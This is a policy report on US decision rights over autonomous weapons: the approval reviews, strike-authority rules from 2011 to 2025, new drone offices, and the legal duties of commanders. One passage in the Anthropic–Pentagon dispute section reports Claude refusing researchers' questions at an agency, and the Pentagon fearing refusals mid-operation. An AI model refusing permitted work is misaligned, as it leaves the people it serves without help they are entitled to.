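In its 2020 AI education strategy, the Pentagon divided its workforce into groups with different learning needs. Senior decision-makers were in a group called "Lead AI", which was to learn more about AI's uses and limits than about how to build it. That division is sensible, but a general course on AI's limits won't necessarily teach them how to interpret a false-alarm rate.

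The department has also struggled to identify the people it can ask about AI. An earlier GAO study of its AI workforce cited a national commission's 2021 warning that a lack of talent was among the greatest obstacles to being ready for AI by 2025. In October 2026 GAO was still asking Congress to make the department assign someone to identify its AI workforce on a timetable.

In the June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11, the president gave the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to develop and implement an AI curriculum. The White House wants "relevant personnel" to learn to use AI systems according to the rules and to keep up with what the most advanced systems can and cannot do. It did not specify whether these personnel include approving officials, or whether they should learn statistics. No results appear to be public, and two months would be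 too short to see an effect on approvals.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that troops need to recognise when not to delegate a decision to a machine. A short course may not teach that, and the aircraft-identification experiment suggests that one could make officers rely on AI more. The department should therefore test officers on realistic weapon reports before and after the course, and again a year later.

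### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that made a system is sometimes the adviser who knows most about it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, argues that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon replies that private companies should not dictate how the military operates.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it insisted on access to it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to its court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused.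 On 3 March he determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and the Pentagon soon ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

The government's best argument is that depending on a company's model is risky. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate mid-operation. Elected governments, unlike companies, also answer to voters for how they fight.

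Anthropic's best argument is that a lawful use can still be a bad idea because the system makes too many mistakes. The company has studied where its model fails, but it may know little about the sensors, boundaries and human checks that a particular weapon would add. It also has a reputation to protect. Neither side's position is a substitute for testing the complete weapon, and public accounts of the dispute do not describe such a test.

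Some senior officers also want a high standard. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets, but he said people must first have confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

Two courts have reached different results under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the supply risk designation made under a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries, ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers but called the broader measures "illegal and baseless".

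Lin also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how the technology works, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to its models in national security systems after delivering them, although the government had suggested that it might. If Lin is right, the department made a basic mistake about a product it was already using, despite having thousands of engineers.

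On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader law, which covers interference by "any person". The majority held that the law does not require bad intentions. The judges thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit military operations even if the company cannot change the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

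Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December. Neither ruling settles whether an AI model is reliable enough to choose targets.

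The dispute could make other companies less candid. Anthropic told the appeals court that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In NSPM-11, the White House also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy, under which suppliers must not be able to block the use of systems that troops depend on. A supplier that bans certain uses by contract does more than warn about them, and the government has good reason not to give suppliers a veto, but it still needs their warnings. It could require developers to disclose every known failure in writing and protect them from losing work for doing so.

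### Certified approvers

One proposal is to make approving officials pass an exam. It could give them a weapon's test report and a description of the area where it would be used, then ask how many attacks would hit the wrong target, what the testers had left out and what further evidence would change the decision. Even a short exam would help distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones. With ten equally difficult questions and a pass mark of eight, someone who gets half of such questions right would pass about 5 per cent of the time, while someone who gets 90 per cent right would pass about 93 per cent of the time.

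Commanders who may approve an autonomous mode are the best candidates for the test, because they often decide quickly and with little help. It could be part of the Capstone course for new generals and admirals, with a version for the more junior officers to whom they delegate. A certificate can become a formality, though, and the example of the fully trained Patriot crew is a reason not to expect too much from one. Officers should take the test again when they move to a weapon that fails in different ways.

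Under secretaries are harder to certify because the president picks them and the Senate confirms them, and it would be strange for an examiner to remove one from a decision. A more practical rule would require each to have a certified adviser who attends the review and records any disagreement. The official would still face the problem of judging advice, but would have at least one adviser whose competence someone had checked.

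### Independent technical sign-off

Another option is to require a signature from someone outside the programme before a weapon can be fielded. The signatory would state whether the tests support the claimed error rate, and for which places and targets. The test director's office could do this, but it would need more staff than it had after Hegseth's cuts.

Britain's responsible AI officers check their organisations' processes, policies and ways to escalate concerns, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). They would not fill this role, because an organisation could have excellent processes and still field a munition that its testers never tried near civilian transmitters.

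A Senate draft of the 2027 defence act would create a robotics command with its own budget and the power to run operational tests, the National Law Review reports. Testers who work beside the users will understand their needs and may finish sooner. But the command would be judging weapons it wants for itself, so someone else should still check its conclusions.

Hegseth's September ban on repeating safety reviews of counter-drone weapons does not apply when a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov. Somebody has to decide whether, for example, moving a weapon from a desert base to an airport is a material change. An independent engineer would judge that better than an office that has to explain every delay.

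The signatory probably should not have a veto. Whether a 2 per cent error rate is acceptable depends on the value of the mission and the lives at risk, and engineers have no special authority over that judgement. Officials could overrule the signatory in writing and send their reasons to Congress, in secret if necessary. It would then be harder for them to claim that nobody had mentioned a technical doubt.

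### Numerical risk limits

The Pentagon already uses numbers to decide who may accept the risk of an accident. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, rates each risk by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is. In its example figures, a potentially fatal hazard counts as "serious" if its chance over an item's lifetime is between one in a million and one in a thousand, and "high" if the chance is greater. The executive who oversees a group of programmes may accept a serious risk, but only the service's top acquisition official may accept a high one.

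A similar scale for autonomous weapons could limit the expected number of wrong attacks per mission and, separately, the chance that many occur at once. A limit on the error rate per object would be less useful, because a commander can increase the number of objects by choosing a busier area or a longer mission. The department could vary the limits by weapon and keep them secret if an enemy could exploit them.

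Showing that a weapon meets a strict limit, such as one wrong attack per 10,000 objects, would take about 30,000 trials without a mistake, most of them simulated. A programme under pressure might choose test conditions that make the weapon look good. NSPM-11 also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, due within 120 days. These could make it harder to choose favourable conditions if they specify the conditions as well as the calculations.

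A limit on risk would make the official's task easier, because an adviser would have to report whether the upper estimate of the weapon's risk exceeds it. An official who approved a weapon above the limit would have to say why.

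## How far decision rights are concentrated at the top

In the United States, a handful of people, most of them civilians, decide which new autonomous weapons the armed forces may have. Far more people can be given authority to order an attack with an approved weapon, and nearly all of them are military personnel.

### Approving, waiving, ordering and refusing

How concentrated a decision right is depends on how many people must agree before it is used, and on how many people hold it at the same time. The power to order an attack alone is highly concentrated if only one commander has it, and widely spread if fifty do.

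| Power | How many must agree | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a weapon in the senior review | Three at each stage | Two civilians and one officer at each stage |
| Waive the review | Two: one asks and one grants | Four officials may ask, but only the Deputy Secretary, a civilian, may grant |
| Order an attack | One | Any commander with engagement authority |
| Refuse a weapon in the senior review | One | Any of the three officials at that stage |

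The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the only military officer with a vote in the senior review. The two reviews and the waiver involve five posts, and civilians hold the other four. All five work under the Secretary of Defense, so their judgments may be less independent than one would expect from five separate posts.

The power to waive the review is the most concentrated of these. An under secretary can request a waiver, so no military officer needs to be involved.

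The power to order attacks can spread widely. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, the four-star regional headquarters usually write the detailed rules first, and commanders at every level can ask for more authority as a mission changes. In a hypothetical case, a joint force commander lets the head of the air component and twelve battery commanders launch radar-hunting munitions, so fourteen people, including the joint force commander, can each order a launch without asking anyone. Outsiders can't count how many people hold this power in real operations, because the rules for most operations are secret.

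Many people can refuse to approve or launch an autonomous weapon, but higher officials can override most of them. A single official can block a weapon at either review, but the Deputy Secretary can waive the review. A battery commander can decide not to launch, but a superior can still order the launch if it is lawful.

### Who could approve a strike, from 2011 to 2025

American strikes on suspected terrorists outside conventional war zones offer the clearest public record of how the power to order attacks has moved up and down the chain of command. People chose these targets. The published rules cover the use of force, not the purchase of weapons, and do not mention autonomous weapons.

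In 2011 and 2012, a strike in Yemen or Somalia needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, and a single objection stopped it. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports this, citing a leaked classified study.

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) sets out President Obama's later rules. An agency that wanted to kill a named person first needed its lawyers' approval. Deputies from eight government bodies then considered the case and reported their chiefs' positions. The agency's head could not delegate the power to approve the strike, and could use it only if the relevant chiefs agreed unanimously and the president knew of the plan. If the chiefs disagreed and the agency still wanted the strike, the president decided, whereas in 2011 an objection would have stopped the strike.

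Except in extraordinary circumstances, the 2013 rules also required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt, but they did not give a percentage. Friedman's survey found that officers are often wrong when they feel almost certain, so even with a strict standard, someone needs to check how often their judgments turn out to be right.

The Trump administration replaced these rules with its *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Agencies proposed a set of "operating principles", which could cover a single operation or a long campaign. Each proposal had to describe the targets, the expected pace of attacks, how long the approval would last and how far down the agency wanted to delegate approval of operations. Officials reviewing it had to consider the risks of not acting, as Hegseth later required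 for counter-drone weapons.

The 2017 rules kept the standard of near certainty about non-combatants. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that sued to make both sets of rules public, the new rules loosened the standard for confirming that the target was present and passed presidential authority to regional commanders. The journalist Charlie Savage, in *Charlie Savage’s Twitter Archive*, calls the Obama approach centralised and the Trump approach decentralised, since operators made decisions within standards set for each country. The Trump approach is similar to launching a munition that searches for its own target, because someone senior approves a kind of target, a place and a period, but under the 2017 rules a person still picked each target.

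President Biden took back the power to approve targets. The White House's *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022) told Congress that November that he had approved new rules. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, the president approved targets by name, and each approval normally lasted until the next annual review. An attack on anyone else needed an exception from the president. But he could grant exceptions in advance as part of a plan for a whole country, so even under these tighter rules he could approve a group of targets at once.

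In February 2025 Hegseth signed a directive easing the limits again, during a meeting with leaders of US Africa Command. Lamothe, a Washington Post reporter, wrote that battlefield commanders could now conduct operations without the high-level approvals that Biden had required. It was unclear whether every regional command had received the same powers. An official told Air Force Times that military leaders thought the previous process was too slow for fleeting targets (*Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, 2025). A senior defence official told CBS News that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster, but would also raise the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

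Between 2013 and 2025, the power to approve these strikes moved down the chain of command, back up, and down again, each time under a new president. An account of who may order an attack can therefore become outdated after an election, even if the weapons haven't changed.

### Colonels and small drones

In *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a Department of Defense memorandum dated 10 July, Hegseth gave lower commanders more power over small drones. Colonels, Navy captains and their equivalents who command units may buy, test and train with drones weighing up to about 55 pounds (25 kilograms), but may not delegate this power further. After testing, the first general, admiral or equivalent civilian in the chain of command may approve large purchases.

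The memo mostly concerns buying and preparing drones. It lets the same commanders grant "authority to operate", which in the Pentagon normally means a cybersecurity approval, not permission to attack. The memo does not give anyone engagement authority. It allows colonels to test autonomous small drones only if the drones are non-lethal and the environment is controlled. Since the memo does not change Directive 3000.09, a colonel who wanted a drone that hunts for enemy soldiers by itself would still need the senior review.

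Hegseth's plans for software could make that review harder to apply. He wants troops to be able to update a drone's software within hours, after an automated security check and a quick authorisation by the command. He also wants units to log data every day so that engineers can retrain the drones' models every night. A drone approved in January could go through more than 300 versions by December. The senior review applies again only when a change is substantial, so someone has to judge whether the latest version has changed substantially from the one the three officials approved. Hegseth's memo also calls for rating the executives who run drone programmes on speed, flexibility and responsiveness, which gives them little reason to ask for another review.

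### One manager for most drones

A year later, Hegseth moved much of the power to buy drones back up the hierarchy. The Department of War (the administration's preferred name for the Defense Department) issued a memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), that created a single manager for most of the Pentagon's drones, robotic vehicles, counter-drone weapons and the software that guides them. The manager reports to the Deputy Secretary. The services keep the largest programmes, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, according to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026).

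The manager decides when a programme may move to its next stage, can direct changes to the services' drone budgets, and can stop any system from being fielded, as far as the law allows. Only the Secretary and Deputy Secretary rank above the manager on buying these systems. The manager may also take control of other organisations' staff, but Hegseth wrote that this power "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces", so a regional commander does not need the manager's permission to attack.

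The memo leaves the senior review in place, and the manager cannot waive it. A new drone that requires the review now needs approval from the manager as well as the three officials.

But the new office may strongly influence what the three officials learn. It oversees operational testing, revises safety certification standards and decides when a system is ready for mass production. It also leads the Pentagon's discussions with Congress about its programmes. The independent testing office monitors only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track buying route, according to a government audit cited by Military Times. The new office, which wants to deliver drones quickly, could therefore supply much of the evidence on whether they are ready.

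There is also some overlap between the three reviewers and this office. The Deputy Secretary chairs a board that directs the manager, and its members include the Vice Chairman and the two under secretaries for engineering and acquisition. The original member list omits the Under Secretary for Policy, but the Deputy Secretary can add members. Some officials might spend months helping a drone programme succeed and then have to judge whether the drone is safe enough to field. Serving on the board should help them understand the drone, but could make it harder for them to refuse it.

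### Autonomous Warfare Command in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, Autonomous Warfare Command was still a plan. Hegseth had announced it on 30 September and set up a team, Project Agincourt, to prepare it. According to the National Law Review, the president can create a combatant command under an existing law and must then notify Congress within 60 days. But Vincent reports that Congress must authorise a new command by statute. The National Law Review is probably right, since it cites the law and the example of Space Command, which President Trump re-established in 2019.

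Congress would still have a say, because the Senate would have to confirm the command's four-star officer and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need a new law. Under a memo of 30 November, officials were to discuss these powers with Congress by 31 December and send the president a nominee by 7 January. According to the memo, without legislation the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command could therefore receive some of these powers even if Congress passed no new law.

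The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would authorise a similar command, as MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports. But the bill has stalled, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests the command may not get into the final version. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money depends on a separate budget bill that may not pass either.

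The command would mainly buy and supply weapons. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* says its purpose is to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military. Hegseth says it would become the department's main buyer of autonomous technology. Vincent's (2026) *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that he also wants to move decisions and money closer to front-line units. One four-star officer could therefore control the overall budget while much more junior people choose what to buy with it.

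It is less clear whether the command would also run operations. Its approved mission includes delivering "persistent combat power", which could mean supplying drones to other commanders or using them in battle itself. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*, thinks it would be a very bad idea for the command to take over the services' drone operations, because drones have to work closely with the forces around them. He prefers a body like the Missile Defense Agency, which develops weapons and hands them over to the services. That seems safer, because a distant headquarters could buy drones well without knowing where its own soldiers are about to move.

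### Formal authority and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority often belongs to whoever has the information.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best. Some projects would be terrible, so neither wants to choose blindly. If the boss learns enough, the boss chooses. If only the subordinate does, the boss accepts the subordinate's recommendation, as long as their interests are similar enough. If neither learns enough, they do nothing.

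Let E be the chance that the boss becomes informed, and e the chance that the subordinate does. If these chances are independent, then

boss makes the choice: E

subordinate's recommendation decides: (1 − E) × e

nothing happens: (1 − E) × (1 − e)

Suppose an under secretary has time to understand only 10 per cent of the cases that arrive, while the office that prepares them understands 80 per cent. The under secretary decides the first 10 per cent. Through its recommendations, the office decides 80 per cent of the rest, or 72 per cent of the total, and nothing happens in the remaining 18 per cent. The under secretary signs every approval but has real authority over only a small share of them.

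The office already made its own choice in 72 per cent of cases. Giving it the formal right to decide would raise that to 80 per cent, a small change in practice, although it would look like a large transfer of power on an organisation chart.

Aghion and Tirole also explain why a boss might choose to delegate decisions. Subordinates who expect to be overruled have less reason to learn about their options, so delegation can make them better informed, though they may also choose what suits them. A battery commander who can order a launch has good reason to study the munition's error rate, but may care more about the battery's safety than about civilians near the target.

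The model includes only the interests of the boss and the subordinate, so it leaves that family out. A commander and a general may agree and yet give too little weight to civilian deaths, and keeping the decision with the general would not fix that.

Formal authority is still useful to an under secretary who cannot study every weapon. The under secretary can refuse to sign without a second source of evidence, or send a tester to observe the trials. Both steps increase the under secretary's real authority without changing the rules.

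### Three signatures and one briefing

An invented example shows how much the source of information matters. Three officials must all approve a weapon. Each of them, judging alone, would pass 30 per cent of bad systems and 90 per cent of good ones. If their judgments are independent, the share of bad systems that gets through is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7 per cent. But if all three rely on the same briefing and reach the same conclusion, 30 per cent get through. The weapon still has three signatures, but the second and third add no protection.

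Independence has a price, because a good system must also convince three people. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when they share a briefing. A rule that required only two of the three to agree would be a compromise:

| How the officials decide | Bad systems approved | Good systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree, judging independently | 2.7% | 73% |
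| All three rely on one briefing | 30% | 90% |
| Two of three must agree, judging independently | 22% | 97% |

On both counts, the two-out-of-three rule does better than a shared briefing. It might be reasonable for a cheap jammer, but it lets through eight times as many bad systems as a unanimous vote, so it would be a poor choice for a weapon that could kill thousands of people if it failed.

How strict the review should be also depends on how many of the systems the services submit are bad. If half of 100 submissions are bad, independent unanimous review stops about 14 more bad systems than the shared briefing would, and rejects about 9 more good ones. That is worthwhile unless losing a good system is considerably worse than fielding a bad one. If only 10 of the 100 are bad, it stops about 3 more bad systems and rejects about 15 more good ones. It is then worthwhile only if fielding a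 bad system is more than five and a half times as harmful as losing a good one.

The waiver is much less protective even if the officials judge independently. Suppose the four officials who may request a waiver, and the Deputy Secretary who may grant it, would each favour 30 per cent of bad systems. The chance that at least one of the four requests a waiver for a given bad system is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. The Deputy Secretary would grant 30 per cent of those requests, so about 23 per cent of bad systems could get through. In practice, the requirement of urgent military need should prevent most of these requests.

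In practice, officials' judgments will be partly independent. If they judge independently half the time and follow one briefing the other half, they will approve about 16 per cent of bad systems. The working group can help because it represents several offices, but its members may all read the same test report. The department could make the judgments more independent by giving officials evidence from different testers and having each write down a view before they meet.

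### The case for deciding at the top

Accountability is easier when few people decide. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people because officials fielded it too early, Congress can question the three who approved it. The June 2026 order on military AI is supposed to preserve "clear lines of accountability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). However, an official can blame the briefing or the other two who signed. Accountability also requires a record of what each person knew, and no such record is public for the senior review.

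Central decisions can also be more consistent, because a single general can apply one standard to every battery. Twelve battery commanders deciding separately may disagree about how much danger to civilians is acceptable, so a family's safety could depend on which battery is nearby. But if the general misunderstands the munition, all twelve batteries make the same mistake, much as a shared software fault can affect every weapon at once. Separate commanders are less likely to all make the same mistake, and one of them may notice the problem early enough to warn the others.

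Political control is probably the strongest argument for deciding at the top. A strike can bring another country into a war or lose the United States an ally, and a battery commander has neither the information nor the democratic mandate to take that risk. Under the 2013 rules, senior officials had to consider the wider regional and international consequences before a strike.

Central control protects civilians only if the people at the top want to protect them. When power is concentrated, fewer people have to agree to loosen a rule. Hegseth eased the strike rules with one directive in 2025. Political control is still worth keeping for decisions that could start or widen a war. It works better if Congress hears about changes quickly and can restrict them, because then a leader who wants looser rules isn't the only one judging whether they are wise.

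### The case for deciding lower down

The usual argument for delegation is speed. Suppose half of all mobile missile launchers drive away within 20 minutes of being spotted, and half of the rest leave in the next 20. If a request takes 40 minutes to reach a general and come back, only a quarter of the launchers will still be there. If a local commander can decide in five minutes, about 84 per cent of the launchers will still be there.

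However, someone might have used the time saved to notice a mistake. Speed is also a much better reason to delegate orders than to delegate approvals for fielding. A launcher may leave in 20 minutes, but a new munition takes months or years to develop, and a fault that gets through the review can affect every unit that receives it. In some emergencies even fielding will be urgent, and the waiver already exists for those.

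Local knowledge is a better argument for delegation in some cases. A battery commander may know that farmers drive through the valley before dawn, or that a type of radar in the munition's target library also guides civilian ships into the harbour. That information can get lost in a report to headquarters. But local commanders may not know about another unit's aircraft or a fault that appeared in trials elsewhere. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was close to the events but had a poor picture of the airspace. Delegation therefore works only if headquarters also gives local commanders the information they lack.

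Units that lose contact with headquarters also need someone who can authorise fire. In air defence, a battery that is cut off can already keep fighting under its own commander. Without such a rule, an enemy could stop a whole force from firing by jamming its radios. But the same jamming may prevent the commander from recalling a munition after launch, so the commander would be allowed to act alone just when the weapon is hardest to control.

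The joint force commander could reduce that risk by deciding in advance what a battery may do if it loses contact. For example, the commander might let it keep shooting down missiles for as long as the attack lasts, but launch no more than two radar-hunting munitions, into one empty area, within the next hour. After that, the battery would have to restore contact before launching any more of them.

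## What the law expects an approving commander to know

The law of war requires feasible precautions before an attack, but it does not specify what error rates a commander must know. Courts ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have gone ahead. No court appears to have ruled yet on how much a commander must understand about an autonomous weapon.

### Article 57 and the states outside it

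Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify targets, refrain from disproportionate attacks, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. "Feasible" means practically possible, given both the military situation and the danger to civilians. If it becomes clear after they give the order that the target is civilian, they must do what they can to cancel the attack.

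The duties in Article 57 cover both the planner who draws a munition's search area and the officer who orders the launch. The article mentions no rank. Switzerland once declared that the duties applied only to commanders of battalions and larger units, but withdrew the declaration in 2005. The decision to approve a weapon for fielding falls under Article 36, which requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 57 does not cover that decision because the officials who make it are not planning an attack.

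The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol. In a 2017 paper for the UN expert group, the US Department of Defense nonetheless accepted a duty to take feasible precautions. The Red Cross, like Sari, regards the precautions in Article 57 as customary law.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that it begins when a person activates the weapon, so the commander must assess at that moment every strike that might follow. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) says that activation alone might not be an attack. But it also expects the commander to assess the risk to civilians from activating the weapon, so the disagreement matters less than it seems.

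### The reasonable commander and the rule against hindsight

In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court, explained how to decide whether an attack was proportionate. Under its test, an attack is disproportionate if someone in the attacker's position, who was reasonably well informed and used that information sensibly, could have foreseen excessive harm to civilians. Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994, and the court convicted him over a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's people.

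This test makes some allowance for danger and haste, but a commander cannot pass it just by being sincere. The outcome of an attack does not decide whether the commander passes either. The tribunal's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), describes a shelling attack in which half the victims were soldiers. The judges still found it disproportionate because of the civilian harm that planners could have expected. The case is a limited guide to autonomous weapons. Galić's troops attacked civilians deliberately, so the judges did not have to decide how well a commander must understand a weapon that makes mistakes.

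The rule against hindsight comes from a weaker precedent. In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to burn homes across northern Norway and force out their inhabitants, supposedly to slow a Soviet advance, which never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charges over the destruction because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time.

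Historians now doubt that Rendulic saw the situation that way. The legal scholar Nobuo Hayashi summarises their findings in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023). Rendulic thought some destruction was necessary, but the plan to devastate the whole region came from the Nazi commissioner for Norway, who won Hitler's approval for it. The judges did not explain why they found Rendulic's conclusion reasonable, and they barely explained the rule's basis in international law.

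Lawyers still apply the rule, but more strictly than they first did. A commander's mistake must have been both honest and reasonable, and Hayashi writes that commanders who fail to check the accuracy of available information act unreasonably and in bad faith. "Bad faith" seems harsh for a tired officer who forgets to ask a question, but "unreasonable" is fair. Piątkowski (2013), in *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare*, applies the rule to commanders who trusted intelligence that later proved outdated or false. If investigators find that an old file led to the strike on the school in Minab, they will also need to ask whether the officers had reason to check it.

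### Whether a reasonable commander must know the error rate

A commander has to estimate the civilian harm to expect from an attack, and can't do so without some idea of how often the weapon picks the wrong target. The ICRC says users must understand the weapon's sensors, its target description and its risk of error in the particular circumstances. If users don't know which other objects could trigger a strike, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate. It compares using a weapon with unpredictable effects to "blind firing".

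The United States comes fairly close to this view. Its 2019 paper says that whether an operator may rely on a machine's assessment of a target depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what other evidence suggests, and how urgent the decision is. If the machine very rarely makes that mistake and intelligence reports support its assessment, relying on it during combat seems reasonable. If the error rate is significant, other evidence contradicts the machine and there is time, the operator should look for more information first. This passage is about software that advises a person, but it would be odd to require a commander to know less when the weapon attacks without anyone checking the target.

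The US Law of War Manual also gives commanders a reason to ask about error rates. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, described its July 2023 revision in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). Commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, and must take feasible precautions to verify targets. They may still act quickly on a good-faith assessment. Krass does not mention error rates. But if only a third of the vehicles that a munition labels "military" near a town are military, the label is poor evidence against the presumption of protection. A commander would need to know that rate to judge how far to rely on the label.

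There are also good arguments against making this a personal duty of every commander. The United States points out that armed forces carry out their legal duties through a chain of command, and that no one person has to perform them all. If a staff officer has studied the test report and set a safe search area, the commander may not need to know the figure. Courts judge commanders on the information available to them, and test data may never reach a battery. Commanders have long fired artillery without knowing exactly how often its fuses fail.

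The comparison with artillery is weaker than it looks, because armies know from long experience where shells land and build this into their planning tables, whereas an autonomous munition's mistakes depend on what is in the street. The division of labour is a better argument, but it only works if someone in the chain has done the checking.

The Red Cross standard can be too strict. It requires "any and all possible strikes" to comply with the law, which no weapon can guarantee. Under it, machine-learning swarms would probably be indiscriminate, because people could describe their behaviour only as a range of probabilities. The same is true of where a shell will land. Commanders can plan around such probabilities, but only if someone has measured them. Critics described in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* think some autonomous weapons are too unpredictable to use lawfully, however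 well the commander understands them.

A sensible standard would require commanders to get a rough estimate of how many of the weapon's attacks will hit the wrong thing in the place where it will be used, and to know what that estimate is based on. They would not need to calculate it themselves. If nobody can give them this information, a reasonable commander should treat that as a reason not to launch.

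### A desert test report and a town

In an invented case, a commander has a munition that attacks the first vehicle it identifies as military. Its test report gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, from trials with 1,000 civilian vehicles in open desert. The commander sends it into a town, where it will pass about 40 civilian vehicles before it reaches an enemy one. At 0.1 per cent, the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle first is about 4 per cent. But among parked cars and walls, the true rate is 5 per cent, and the chance is

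1 − 0.95⁴⁰

or about 87 per cent. The munition hits a minibus and kills nine people.

Whether the commander broke the law depends on what information was available. The table gives only probable answers because no court has decided such a case.

| What the commander was told | Who could have been asked | Time to decide | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate, but not where the trials took place | Nobody, because the radio link was down | Ten minutes, under attack | A reasonable mistake |
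| The rate and that the trials were in desert | A test engineer, by phone | Two days | A failure to take feasible precautions |
| The rate and that the trials were in desert | Nobody, because the radio link was down | Ten minutes, under attack | Depends on whether another weapon would have worked |
| An engineer's written assurance that the trials covered towns | The same engineer | Two days | A reasonable mistake by the commander; the engineer may have to answer |
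| That the munition often mistakes minibuses for troop carriers | The engineer who gave the warning | Two days | Recklessness |

The commander who had two days and a telephone has the weakest excuse for not knowing that nobody had tested the munition in a town. One call would have been enough to find out, and a reasonable commander would not have needed statistics to make it, because a town is obviously different from a desert.

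The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, another commentary on the Manual, notes that what counts as feasible has also changed with new ways of gathering information. If a battery's crew could look up the trial conditions on a tablet in 30 seconds, ten minutes would be plenty of time to check them.

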